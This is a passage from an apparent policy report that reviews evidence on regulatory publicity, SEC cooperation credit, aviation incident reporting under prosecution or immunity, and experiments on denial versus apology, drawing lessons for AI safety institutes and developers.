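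Publicity may also affect companies through their customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release. It also quotes Johnson, who says a former OSHA director heard from company lawyers that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

At later inspections, firms just above the cutoff had 1.40 fewer violations than firms just below it, against an average of 2.54, which suggests that being named did not make firms less compliant. This rests on only 468 inspections, and the difference is no longer statistically significant without the visits that followed complaints, referrals or accidents. David Michaels, who headed OSHA from 2009 to 2017, personally criticised DuPont in a 2015 press release over four deaths at a Texas plant. He recalled that the company's chief executive came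 to see him afterwards.

An AI safety institute can often publish its findings. The OSHA results suggest that publishing findings about one developer can also influence its rivals, as long as someone with leverage over those rivals reads the findings and cares. AI engineers seldom belong to unions, but many could easily change jobs. This may give them similar leverage, though nobody has tested the idea.

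### The price of not cooperating

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, offers lighter penalties to firms that report their own misconduct or help its investigations. The size of these reductions, called cooperation credit, roughly indicates how much more a firm pays if it refuses to help.

Files, Martin and Rasmussen (2012), in *The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation*, examined 1,059 cases that the SEC and the Justice Department brought over misleading accounts between 1978 and 2011. They counted a firm as cooperative if the official documents stated that its cooperation had influenced the penalty. Cooperation was associated with a 35% lower penalty, worth about $6 million to an average firm. A firm that also ran an independent internal investigation and handed over the results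 paid 47% less.

However, cooperation also raised the estimated chance that the agencies would charge the firm, from 75.7% to 87.5%. Each case involved action against somebody, but not always against the firm itself. Suppose the penalty is $17.3 million without credit for cooperation, the average in the sample, and $11.3 million with it. The expected penalty is then 0.757 × $17.3 million, or $13.1 million, without credit and 0.875 × $11.3 million, or $9.9 million, with it. Cooperation therefore cuts the penalty itself by about a third, but the expected penalty by only about a quarter.

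For some firms, even that saving may be too small to justify cooperating. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, followed 585 firms that the SEC had pursued and found that legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, far less than the firms lost through damaged reputations. A manager who expects a formal charge to drive away customers and lenders may rationally prefer a lower chance of being charged to a smaller fine.

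Earlier estimates of the link between cooperation and penalties vary widely. Files (2012), in *SEC enforcement*, studied firms that had corrected their published accounts. Among the 127 that the SEC sanctioned, an internal investigation was associated with a penalty $37.4 million lower on average. Files and colleagues cite a study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin that found no link between cooperation and the total penalties on firms and individuals combined.

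The main weakness of the 35% figure is that the statistical model corrects for the agencies' choice of which firms to charge, but not for firms' choice of whether to cooperate. Firms received credit more often when the misconduct did not involve fraud, so some of the discount may reflect milder offences, although the researchers controlled for many features of each case. The data also record credit rather than cooperation itself, so a firm that helped but got no credit counts as uncooperative. Cal Corporate Law's *Should Your Company Auto-Critique?* (2011) asks how likely a company is to actually get the reward. The figure could also understate the reward for cooperating, because firms that avoid charges have no penalty to measure. In a speech published by the SEC (2024), its enforcement director said that staff may recommend no charges against a party that cooperates.

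Rasmussen, Files and Martin (2018) extended the sample to 1,162 cases in the later, published version of this research, *Regulator-Cited Cooperation Credit and Firm Value*, and found that remediation and self-reporting best explained which firms got credit. A firm that publicly denies any wrongdoing can hardly claim to have reported it, so it probably loses most of the discount. A firm that hands over every document but disputes the SEC's reading of the law has a better chance of keeping some of it.

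The one-third discount gives companies little reason to cooperate when the SEC is unlikely to impose a penalty. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* (2025) reports that the SEC's monetary settlements with public companies and their subsidiaries fell by 45% in fiscal 2025, to a record low. An AI safety institute has no penalties to discount, so it has to offer developers something else, such as useful test results.

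### Donations and pollution fines

A firm can also seek help from politicians without any public quarrel. In *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021) used close elections to deal with the selection effect that weakened Gordon and Hafer's evidence on nuclear plants. They looked at companies whose political action committees, the funds through which American firms give to candidates, had backed someone in a congressional race decided by less than five percentage points. Luck plays a large part in such races, so a company whose candidates mostly won narrowly gained political connections partly by chance, and the researchers could compare it with a company whose candidates mostly lost narrowly.

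The sample has 4,805 observations, each covering one firm in one year, from elections between 1980 and 2010. The researchers matched them with the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) enforcement of the Clean Air Act. Firms with more winning candidates faced as many investigations as other firms, and air monitors near their plants recorded similar pollution, but these firms received fewer penalties and smaller fines. When a firm's share of winners rose by one standard deviation, or 32 percentage points, its fines fell by about 4.4%. Freeman News' *New study shows politically connected firms receive preferential treatment from EPA* wrongly presents the 4.4% as the whole gap between connected and unconnected firms. By the same estimate, a firm whose candidates had all won would pay about 13% less in fines than one whose candidates had all lost.

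These percentages are not very reliable, because most firms in most years paid no fine. The researchers had to use a logarithmic scale adjusted to accept zeros, and on such a scale the percentage depends partly on whether fines are in dollars or thousands of dollars. The finding that connected firms received fewer penalties is more reliable. The effect was larger for firms that had given a candidate the legal maximum of $10,000 and for those with ties to senior politicians or members of the committees that set the EPA's budget. Penalties rose again after a firm's ally lost office, which also suggests that the politician had influenced them.

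Heitz and colleagues conclude that ties to Republicans helped and ties to Democrats did not. Their estimates of the effect on the size of fines hardly support this, since they are about the same for both parties and merely less precise for Democrats. State governments provide better evidence of a party difference. González and You, in *Money and Cooperative Federalism*, studied EPA lawsuits from 1998 to 2021 and found that state agencies were less likely to join a case if the defendant had given money to Republican state legislators.

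Gordon and Hafer found leniency in monitoring, whereas the EPA investigated politically connected firms as often as others but punished them less. A researcher who counted only the EPA's investigations would have concluded that political ties had no effect, so the measured effect of a conflict can depend on which stage of enforcement is studied.

All the firms in the comparison were donors, so the study does not show how firms that do not donate fare. It also does not show whether a politician called the agency or officials held back without being asked. Officials may not need to be asked. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Battleground States Get a Break from Regulators?* (2016) reports that the EPA was much less likely to find Clean Water Act violations in states where presidential elections are close.

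### How agencies react to criticism

In *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013) measured how long two divisions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, took to decide on warning letters to companies. The divisions decided faster when press coverage of their work protecting consumers was more critical and more slowly when it was favourable. The effect appeared only in periods of fairly intense coverage.

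Nearly all the criticism was that the FDA enforced too little, so the study shows how officials respond to demands for more enforcement, not whether they slow down when a company calls them overzealous. The result fits Leaver's model, because a harmful drug on the market is a mistake that outsiders can see. However, the criticism may not have caused the faster letters, because a scandal over a dangerous product can produce both bad headlines and clear evidence, and clear evidence alone would speed up a letter. Faster letters may also be less careful.

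Agencies also change what they say in response to criticism. *Organizational reputation, the content of public allegations, and regulatory communication* (Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2015) analyses how Israel's banking regulator answered public comments between 1996 and 2012. The regulator tended to deny claims that it was too strict, but was more likely to admit a problem when critics called it too lenient, though it mostly blamed others. A firm that accuses a regulator of overreach should therefore expect a rebuttal. But the data do not cover the regulator's later decisions, and a regulator may defend its past decisions in public while becoming more cautious about the next one.

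Maor, Gilad and Bloom (2013) found in *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence* that the regulator tended to stay silent on subjects where its reputation was strong or that fell outside its remit. It spoke up about core work for which its reputation was weaker. An agency that ignores an attack may therefore be confident, although Maor warns in *Taking Stock* that political pressure can also keep an agency quiet.

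Critics of this research argue that the habits of the news media shape what agencies say, and that clever communication only postpones trouble. Maor replies in the same review that agencies vary their response with the accusation and with the strength of their reputation, which suggests that they choose it deliberately. This reasonably answers the first objection, but both Israeli studies concern a single regulator, and a bank supervisor with firm legal powers can safely be blunter than an evaluator.

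### The missing data on attacks by firms

The Israeli data come closest to measuring a firm's public attack on its regulator, because they include complaints of excessive regulation, which a company under investigation would be expected to make. They record the regulator's answer but not whom it later inspected or fined. The SEC data record penalties but don't show why a firm received no cooperation credit. It may have denounced the agency on television, quietly withheld documents or done only the legal minimum, so the 35% discount doesn't estimate how much a public fight would add to a penalty.

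The EPA results are also a poor guide to open conflict, because officials may be less willing to do a donor a favour when the public is watching. If a large donor attacks the agency in the press and then escapes a fine, journalists will ask why, which gives the official a new reason to be strict. But the attack might also give the donor's political allies an excuse to step in. The close-election data cannot show which effect is stronger.

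Researchers could fill part of this gap with existing records. They could search news archives for when and how each firm publicly attacked a regulator, then compare how the regulator treated the firm's competitors before and after the attack. The competitors did not choose the fight, so the strength of the attacker's case would distort the comparison less. Separately, the OSHA cutoff could help test whether publicity leads firms to fight regulators. If firms with penalties just above $40,000 challenged them more often than firms with penalties just below, the press releases would be the most likely reason.

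## What happens to safety reports when legal conflict rises or falls

Enforcement records show little of what firms and their employees keep from a safety body. Aviation offers partial evidence, because pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes and near misses, and these reports are counted. If fear of prosecution discourages reporting, the count should fall after a trial and rise after a law that protects people who report. The Netherlands and Denmark provide one case of each, only a few years apart.

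### Three controllers on trial

On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a truck towing a Boeing 747 across the runway and managed to stop. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, explains why the controllers cleared the take-off. An assistant controller passed on her interpretation of unclear radio messages about the tow. A trainee saw the tow at the runway's edge on his radar screen and concluded that it had finished crossing. The buttons for the runway's stop lights had ambiguous labels, and the trainee's coach was also working as supervisor. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, investigated and made 23 recommendations, all about equipment, staffing and procedures.

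About two years after the incident, the aviation prosecutor charged all three controllers with endangering people or property. In August 2001 a judge fined the trainee and the coach about $450 and acquitted the assistant. On appeal in 2002, a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no penalty.

Accounts of the case usually add that controllers' incident reports fell by 50%. The counts come from LVNL, which had a stake in them because it employed the defendants, thought the prosecutor should have charged the organisation instead, and wanted the law changed. Julian Moxon of *Flight International* reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, cited the 50% figure while pressing for laws to shield controllers from prosecution. LVNL (2024) wrote that the fall had let it show the harm of prosecution "numerically" to the Dutch government and European bodies.

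LVNL's yearly figures for occurrences caused by air traffic control appear in CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, a publication of the industry's international association.

| Year | Reported occurrences | Legal events |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Charges in preparation |
| 2001 | 36 | First verdict, August |
| 2002 | 26 | Guilty verdicts on appeal, no penalty |
| 2003 | 27 | |
| 2004 | 45 | Still no legal protection for reporters |

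The fall from 2000 to 2002 is 42%, which the "50%" figure rounds up. It covers only events for which controllers were responsible, a small class compared with the roughly 2,000 reports of all kinds that LVNL now analyses each year. Fear of prosecution should affect reports of these events most, but such small numbers also vary a good deal by chance. If controllers had made and reported mistakes at a constant rate, five yearly counts would still differ this much about one time in twenty. The count for 2000 may have been unusually high, and the series has no earlier years to compare it with. LVNL was also fixing the faults its investigators had found, so some of the fall could reflect fewer mistakes.

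Controllers' comments at the time suggest that they were afraid. Job Brüggen, LVNL's safety manager, recalled in the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* that staff shouted "Gestapo in the house" when an investigator entered the control room, and that controllers refused to file reports that could get them punished. According to CANSO, controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigations. These accounts make a real drop in reporting likely, though its size is uncertain.

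The drop was also temporary. The number of reports was back to 45 in 2004, two years before Dutch law began to protect people who reported, so that protection cannot explain the recovery.

LVNL and the airline KLM had meanwhile asked police, prosecutors and legislators for a change, but got little beyond a suggestion that anyone afraid of prosecution should find another job. Progress came after LVNL went to the press and members of parliament began to question ministers. Under the eventual rules, prosecutors do not pursue an unintentional violation that they know about only from the mandatory report, unless it involved gross negligence. LVNL now informs prosecutors directly of serious incidents and says they have brought no case in commercial aviation for more than ten years.

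Astrid Nienhuis, who prosecuted the three controllers, sees the trial as "the solid start of Just Culture", the aviation term for tolerating honest mistakes while punishing gross negligence. She thinks a criminal case was necessary because LVNL had been trying to keep the police and the courts out. She may be right that the trial eventually led the two sides to negotiate, but a 2003 European directive required the Netherlands to write new reporting rules, so some negotiation would probably have happened without the trial.

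### What pilots and controllers told Houtman

In the master's thesis *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, Houtman (2009) used 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires to study how prosecution affects reporting. The interviewees included pilots, controllers, police officers, lawyers, judges and insurers. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining LVNL, and he found most of his interviewees through personal contacts and introductions. The questionnaires went to student pilots he had helped train. Several people who had directly experienced a prosecution declined to talk.

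In Houtman's interviews, pilots and controllers saw the courts as a threat, and some reported only what flight recorders or other people would have revealed anyway. But they seldom gave fear of prosecution as their first reason for staying silent. These findings support a narrower claim than his conclusion that he has proved that judicial investigations reduce reporting. He also attributes a 2001 dip in LVNL's reports to the sentencing, although the first verdict came only in August of that year.

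He also asked two Dutch airlines about reporting after accidents that had led to judicial investigations, one of which ended in a prosecution. Neither airline had seen a fall in reports that it could connect with the case. Both operated under the same criminal law as LVNL, which suggests that prosecution does not always reduce reporting. Houtman suggests that alarm spreads faster in a control tower because controllers talk to many colleagues during a shift, while a pilot works with one, but he did not test this.

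In *Drawing the Line*, a paper filed with the Dutch parliament, Hudson lists other reasons people stay silent: embarrassment, loyalty to colleagues, fear of superiors, and the belief that nothing will change. He cites a study of a petrochemical company in which workers' near-miss reports contained more hardware faults and fewer organisational ones than the company's accidents did. Workers probably reported what they thought management would fix. The number of reports can therefore stay steady while what people are willing to report changes.

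### Denmark's offer of immunity

In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers did not report their errors. A parliamentary committee took up the question, and a new law came into force in August 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes the law, which requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report safety events and allows the state to fine those who do not. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, except after an accident or in cases of sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Breaching a reporter's confidentiality is also an offence.

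If a pilot reports a situation that a controller created, the law protects the controller only if he or she reports it too. Employers can still retrain people or withdraw their certification when safety requires it, but not as a punishment.

*A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government group, states that Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. This 65-fold increase is misleading because the two totals cover different kinds of event. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so all 15 of the earlier reports were apparently of this kind. Reports of these events therefore roughly tripled, and the other 930 or so reports concerned events that controllers had not previously reported.

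Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, gives a smaller figure for flight operations, where reports rose by more than 75%. The authorities received 3,617 reports of all types in 2002. Many described situations that could have put an aircraft on the same runway as another aircraft or a vehicle, which was the danger at Schiphol. The regulator and the service providers acted on these reports.

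A change in how often aircraft came too close cannot plausibly explain a tripling within a year, so people must have become more willing to report. The reason is less clear, because immunity, confidentiality and the legal duty to report all arrived together. Air traffic control also introduced electronic forms, briefed its controllers and set up an investigation department that sent feedback to each reporter. The duty alone might have achieved little, since Dutch pilots and controllers admitted in Houtman's interviews that they left out incidents the law required them to report.

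### American airlines lose their reporting programmes

Reporting can also collapse when no one is prosecuted. In the United States, many airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report their own errors to a committee of the airline, the union and the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Retraining and other corrections generally replace penalties. Each programme depended on an agreement that all three parties had to renew every two years.

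Pilots at Delta left their safety reporting programme in December 2006 and returned in January 2009. In late 2008, the pilot programmes at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways also lapsed. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) says the common cause was disagreement over whether an airline could penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake. NBC DFW reported that the union at American accused the airline of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent mistakes. American's programme, the oldest in the country, ended during contract negotiations, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008).

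The unions and the airlines both said they supported safety reporting, but the renewal rule let a labour dispute between them end it. American Airlines' flight safety manager thought the problems would probably not have arisen without the rule. The safety chairman of the main pilots' union defended renewal, arguing that the programmes depend on trust, which new people have to rebuild.

Nobody knows how much safety information was lost because of the lapses. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) found that the FAA had no national collection of ASAP data. FAA inspectors' quarterly summaries typically gave the number of reports but not their nature, and the airlines' confidentiality terms prevented the auditors from seeing the original reports. Pilots could still report to a separate NASA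 system, but NASA removes the airline's identity from its database, so outsiders cannot check whether pilots at the four airlines switched to that system.

In an estimate that circulated at the time, the Flight Safety Foundation and others predicted that 98% of voluntarily disclosed information would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The estimate covers voluntary programmes in general and does not measure what happened at the four airlines. It also came from an organisation that was campaigning for legal protection of the data. The campaign was based on a real grievance. After a Comair jet crashed in Kentucky in 2006, killing 49 people, federal courts ordered the airline to release its ASAP reports because Congress had never passed a law to keep them confidential.

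The inspector general's office also found that protection could go too far. In January 2006 a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while two pilots ran an engine to help him trace an oil leak. The pilots reported the death to their airline's ASAP within a day, and the committee accepted the report. The FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the same airline. The auditors objected that government investigators examine every accident anyway, so the programme gained no significant information by treating the pilots leniently. They also found that airlines received reports of the same errors quarter after quarter and proposed the same remedies, which suggests that some programmes collected reports without fixing the problems they described.

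### Firms that confess to a regulator

Firms sometimes disclose more to a strict regulator than to a lenient one, so fear does not always suppress disclosure. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied an EPA programme that reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. Facilities that had recently faced enforcement measures were more likely to report violations, as were those with legal immunity for what they disclosed.

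Inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, so the facilities they visited may have had more violations to report. Even so, the two findings are consistent, since a recent inspection reminds a firm that it may be caught and immunity reduces the penalty for confessing. Later work by the same researchers, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, found that regulators' surveillance did more than their threats to make firms keep promises to police themselves.

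Enforcement can discourage or encourage reporting, depending on the chance of being caught and the discount for coming forward. Suppose a firm has broken a rule and will pay a penalty F if caught, which happens with probability q. Reporting the violation makes a penalty certain but reduces it by a fraction d. Silence costs qF on average and reporting costs (1 − d)F, so reporting is cheaper when d is greater than 1 − q. The discount must exceed 90% if the chance of being caught is 10%, and 50% if the chance is 50%. The SEC's cooperation credit, a discount of about a third, makes reporting cheaper only when firms expect more than about a two-in-three chance of being caught.

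Dutch controllers in 2001 got no discount on penalties for reporting, so on this reasoning they should have reported only what was certain to come out. Some of Houtman's interviewees described something close to this. The Danish law raised the discount, d, to 1 for most errors and added a fine for not reporting. An environmental inspection instead raises q, the chance that a problem comes out without a report. After the death in El Paso, q was already 1, so immunity gained nothing.

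The calculation leaves out embarrassment and effort, and it doesn't distinguish between people and companies, which have different things to lose. A controller who reports a mistake risks a criminal record or the loss of a career, while most of the benefit goes to passengers and the employer. A company can pay a fine out of revenue, and it gains from fixing a fault before it causes an accident.

The company also depends on its staff for most of what it could disclose. If managers respond to a regulator's pressure by disciplining staff, the firm may become more willing to report but learn less that is worth reporting. At the four American airlines, pilots gave up protection from the regulator's penalties because they did not trust their employers. The most promising combination is therefore to inspect the firm closely and protect the individuals who speak up. The same applies to AI developers,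 whose incident disclosures of 2026 could include only what their staff had noticed and passed on. An AI safety institute without a right to inspect can do little to make a developer more afraid of being found out, but it can offer confidentiality to the engineers who talk to it.

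## Experiments and surveys on public trust

Most people cannot check a safety finding themselves, so when a firm and a safety body disagree, they have to decide whom to believe. Psychologists have tested how people judge someone who denies an accusation, and public administration scholars have tested how people judge a regulator that publishes its decisions. None of these experiments showed participants a dispute between a firm and a safety body, so they provide only indirect evidence about how people judge such disputes.

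### An accusation, a reply and a ruling

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked business students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed job interview in which the recruiter told the candidate that her last employer blamed her for a tax return that understated a client's income. The accusation was either that she had not known the tax code well enough, a failure of competence, or that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She either apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. The 200 students in the first experiment saw only the interview, while the 444 in the second also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that either found her guilty or cleared her.

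In a pilot study, students rated their willingness to hire a job candidate at 4.84 out of 7. After a recruiter said, without offering proof, that she had falsified a return, the rating was 2.00. Other students, who also heard her deny it, gave 4.45. When a ruling followed the denial, the rating was 2.82 if it found her guilty and 5.67 if it cleared her. Students largely believed whoever had spoken last. But the board that issued the ruling was also the most authoritative speaker, since it had audited her files, and she did not respond to it. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the ruling would have changed the ratings if she had called the board biased.

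Whether she did better to apologise or deny depended on the charge.

| Charge and later ruling | Integrity rating, apology | Integrity rating, denial | Willingness to hire, apology | Willingness to hire, denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, no ruling | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Ignorance, found guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate, no ruling | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Deliberate, found guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

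Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how people interpret a single act. In their account, people treat one poor performance as weak evidence about ability, since anyone can have a bad day, so they can believe a promise to do better. But people assume that an honest person never cheats, so they take one admitted fraud as proof of dishonesty, and a promise adds little. The data fit the explanation for fraud better than the one for poor performance. After the charge of ignorance, an apology improved the candidate's rating for honesty but hardly changed her rating for competence (4.56, against 4.46 after a denial).

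When a job candidate was accused of ignorance and then proved guilty, having denied it hurt her more than having apologized, because she now looked dishonest as well as careless. When the accusation was deliberate fraud, a candidate whose denial was proved false got about the same integrity rating as one who had confessed, though students were much less willing to hire the one who had lied. Kim and colleagues worry that people punish false denials so lightly that a guilty person has good reason to try one.

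Their figures allow a rough estimate of when a false denial works better than an apology. If the candidate did falsify the return, denying it rather than apologising gains her 0.88 points on the hiring scale if nobody proves it (4.45 − 3.57) and loses her 1.25 points if somebody does (4.07 − 2.82). Denial is therefore better if the chance of proof is below 0.88 / (0.88 + 1.25), or about 41%. If the charge is ignorance, apology is better on this scale whatever the chance of proof. The estimate combines results from two groups of students and depends on an unusually mild ruling, which let the candidate keep her licence. The guilty ruling also used the word "malfeasance" even when the charge was only ignorance.

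The threshold depends on the safety body, which matters more than its exact value. An agency that can demand documents and publish a firm conclusion raises the chance of proof and makes a false denial not worth the risk. An AI evaluator that loses access to a model after a dispute may never prove anything, so a developer that has misled it has more reason to deny it.

Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, repeated the competence half of the experiment with 204 employees in Switzerland. This candidate had sent a confidential email to her whole department. Trust in her averaged 5.34 when she apologised and 4.58 when she denied it, a gap of 0.67 standard deviations. Participants then learned that she had helped to keep a local volleyball club going. This raised trust about equally in both groups, so the gap remained. In the denial version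 she also blamed her supervisor's instructions, which may explain part of the gap.

### When the accused is a company

People may judge a company more cynically than a job applicant. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) had 282 students at a Swedish university read newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented energy company suspected of bribing foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, the investigation was unfinished and the supposed recipients denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, a hidden camera had filmed an Indian official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. The company either apologised or called the allegations groundless.

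The researchers expected denial to backfire against the video, but it did not. With weak evidence, students rated the company's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. With strong evidence, the ratings were 3.16 and 2.43. Denial lost its advantage in ratings of the company's ability and students' willingness to rely on it, but did no worse than apology.

Students rated the strong evidence at only 4.84 out of 7, so they did not regard it as proof. Nobody ruled on the case, and students answered minutes after reading the denial, so there was no time for it to be disproved. Fuoli and colleagues add that Swedes, who live in one of the world's least corrupt countries, may have found the bribery hard to believe. Denial also did not leave the company in good standing, since even its best integrity rating was below the middle of the scale.

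Fuoli and colleagues review earlier experiments on companies, most of which found that apology helped a firm's image more than denial did. These experiments mainly used accidents such as plane crashes and faulty products, where a firm could hardly deny that something had gone wrong. Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2024) also support apology in *Corporate apologies are effective because reform signals are weighted more heavily*, arguing that people care more about the promise of reform than about the admission of guilt.

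Safety disputes usually start with a fault or an accident, so on this evidence a company that wants to keep public trust should normally admit the fault. The advice changes if managers are accused of hiding a fault they knew about. It also doesn't account for lawsuits, where plaintiffs can use an apology against the company, so its lawyers may prefer a denial even when the public would not.

Firms bound by a party agreement face a related difficulty because they have promised not to comment at all. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies in which refusing to comment was a poor response to charges about either competence or integrity. A firm that stays silent neither rebuts the charge nor promises to improve. An investigator that asks a manufacturer to stay quiet for a year is therefore asking it to accept a loss of trust, which may help explain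 why some firms break the agreement.

A firm may also gain by making its accuser look unreliable. Fuoli and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Griffin and others, in which people thought better of a company blamed for a poisoning when the report came from a source with little credibility. The result shows what a company would gain if its accuser lost credibility, but it does not show that a company can destroy a respected agency's credibility by insulting it, because the experimenters chose the source.

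When a firm is right, a public correction helps a little. *Countering Corporate Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies with 5,650 participants, found that organisations' responses to false claims reduced belief in those claims by 0.24 standard deviations and improved attitudes to the organisation by 0.19. The claims were the kind of misinformation that spreads on social media. Readers would probably be more resistant to a correction of an official finding, because they have better reason to believe the official.

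### What regulators gain by publishing

*Regulators as guardians of trust? (2024)* tested whether publishing firms' faults damages trust in the whole industry. The representative survey experiment involved 5,303 people in the Netherlands and used 12 versions of a regulator's disclosure about consumer rights, healthcare safety or nuclear plant safety. Disclosure generally raised trust in the regulated sector, but the effect was small and varied with the subject and the wording. Because a sample of that size can detect differences too slight to matter, the finding is more useful as evidence against serious harm than as evidence of a benefit.

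Explaining a decision also seems to help the regulator itself. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019) told some of 1,546 Dutch participants how a regulator had handled a firm that broke the rules. The regulator first gave the firm recommendations and time to improve, then fined it when the violations continued. Participants found the fine more acceptable than the initial patience. Information about the decisions raised trust overall, but giving the reasons for them had a larger effect only for the schools inspectorate.

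Tougher enforcement may do little to raise public trust in a regulator under attack. Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues (2024), in *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, tested the effect of enforcement style on 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway. They varied whether an agency applied its rules strictly, whether it punished or educated offenders, and whether it took the firm's view into account. Information about enforcement had no overall effect on trust. Very strict and very punitive styles raised trust slightly, but not consistently across countries or kinds of regulation.

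Whether the agency listened to the firm made no detectable difference, although the researchers had expected listening to make the agency look captured. This is encouraging for any safety body that wants to hear a company's objections before it publishes. However, participants read only about an agency that considered the firm's view. Withdrawing a finding after the firm had campaigned against it would look much more like surrender, and the study did not test that.

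Safety bodies also make mistakes, and firms have an incentive to publicise them. In Leaver's model, officials treat firms leniently because they fear this. Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra (2018), in *Breaking bad news without breaking trust*, surveyed the Dutch public five days before a regulator issued a press release about its own error and ran an experiment two days after it. The press release did not make people see the regulator as less trustworthy. The researchers suggest that the regulator "stole thunder" by breaking the news first. The study covers only one agency and one error, but it suggests that a body accused of a real mistake loses less trust by admitting it early than its staff may fear.

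Trust in a firm can also depend on trust in whoever oversees it. *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens' trust in firms (2023)* found that people trusted a firm less under alternatives to traditional state regulation. But when they trusted the regulator highly, their trust in the firm increased even if the regulator relied on the firm's pledges. Many of AI developers' safety commitments are voluntary pledges, so developers may benefit from a respected AI safety institute. A developer that persuades the public that the institute is incompetent could give people less reason to believe its own promises.

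Trust in both the developer and the regulator can also fall when a serious failure leads people to ask why the regulator missed it. Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues note that people often see scandals as regulatory failures but seldom notice the harm that regulators prevent. A firm that denies a fault and calls the agency biased can therefore leave the public believing both that the firm was at fault and that the agency is biased.

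### AstraZeneca's vaccine figures

In March 2021 the drugmaker AstraZeneca and its overseers disagreed in public about early results from the American trial of its Covid-19 vaccine. The company announced the results on 22 March. According to The Week's *U.S. health officials say AstraZeneca may have skewed vaccine 'efficacy data'*, it put the vaccine's efficacy at 79% against symptomatic illness and 100% against severe illness or hospitalisation. It also reported no increased risk of blood clots.

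The data and safety monitoring board, an independent panel of medical experts, oversaw the trial. That night it told the company and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a government research institute, that the announcement might contain outdated information. Soon after midnight, NIAID published the complaint in a statement that WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) called "unusual". NIAID said the figures might give an incomplete view of the vaccine's efficacy and urged the company to work with the board on newer figures. IFLScience reported that the published data stopped at 17 February.

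An AstraZeneca spokesman said the company was "looking into" the charge, according to KFF Health News. Two days later, the company lowered its estimate of the vaccine's efficacy from 79% to 76%, meaning that the vaccine would protect 76 of every 100 people who would otherwise have fallen ill.

Neither the board nor the institute could fine the company, but the board was monitoring the trial data itself, so a false denial would very likely have been exposed. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that a quick correction was therefore the sensible response. An AI safety institute is in a similar position to the board when a developer exaggerates a model's test results, provided the institute has run its own tests and not just seen the developer's summary.

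The wording of the complaint may have mattered too. "Outdated information" can mean that a company was in a hurry or that it picked the more flattering figures, just as the same tax return could be a mistake or a fraud. If a safety body calls an error a mistake, the firm still has a reason to admit it. If the body alleges deceit, the experiments suggest that the firm will do better, at least for a while, by denying it. When the body does not yet know which it was, a neutral description is more accurate and more likely to produce a correction.

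The institute's public statement risked adding to doubts about vaccines. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIAID, said that the vaccine was very likely good but that the episode might "contribute to the hesitancy" about vaccines, ContagionLive reported. He blamed the company's press release. But the institute chose to publish its complaint at midnight instead of waiting a day or two for a corrected figure. If it had waited, people would have kept relying on a number that the trial's own monitors doubted.

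It was reasonable to trust AstraZeneca's press releases less after this, but a difference of three percentage points was a poor reason to refuse the vaccine. Surveys that measure only whether people trust a company cannot distinguish doubt about its press releases from refusal of its product. A safety body should want people to be able to doubt the press releases without refusing the product.

### Why polls cannot isolate a dispute

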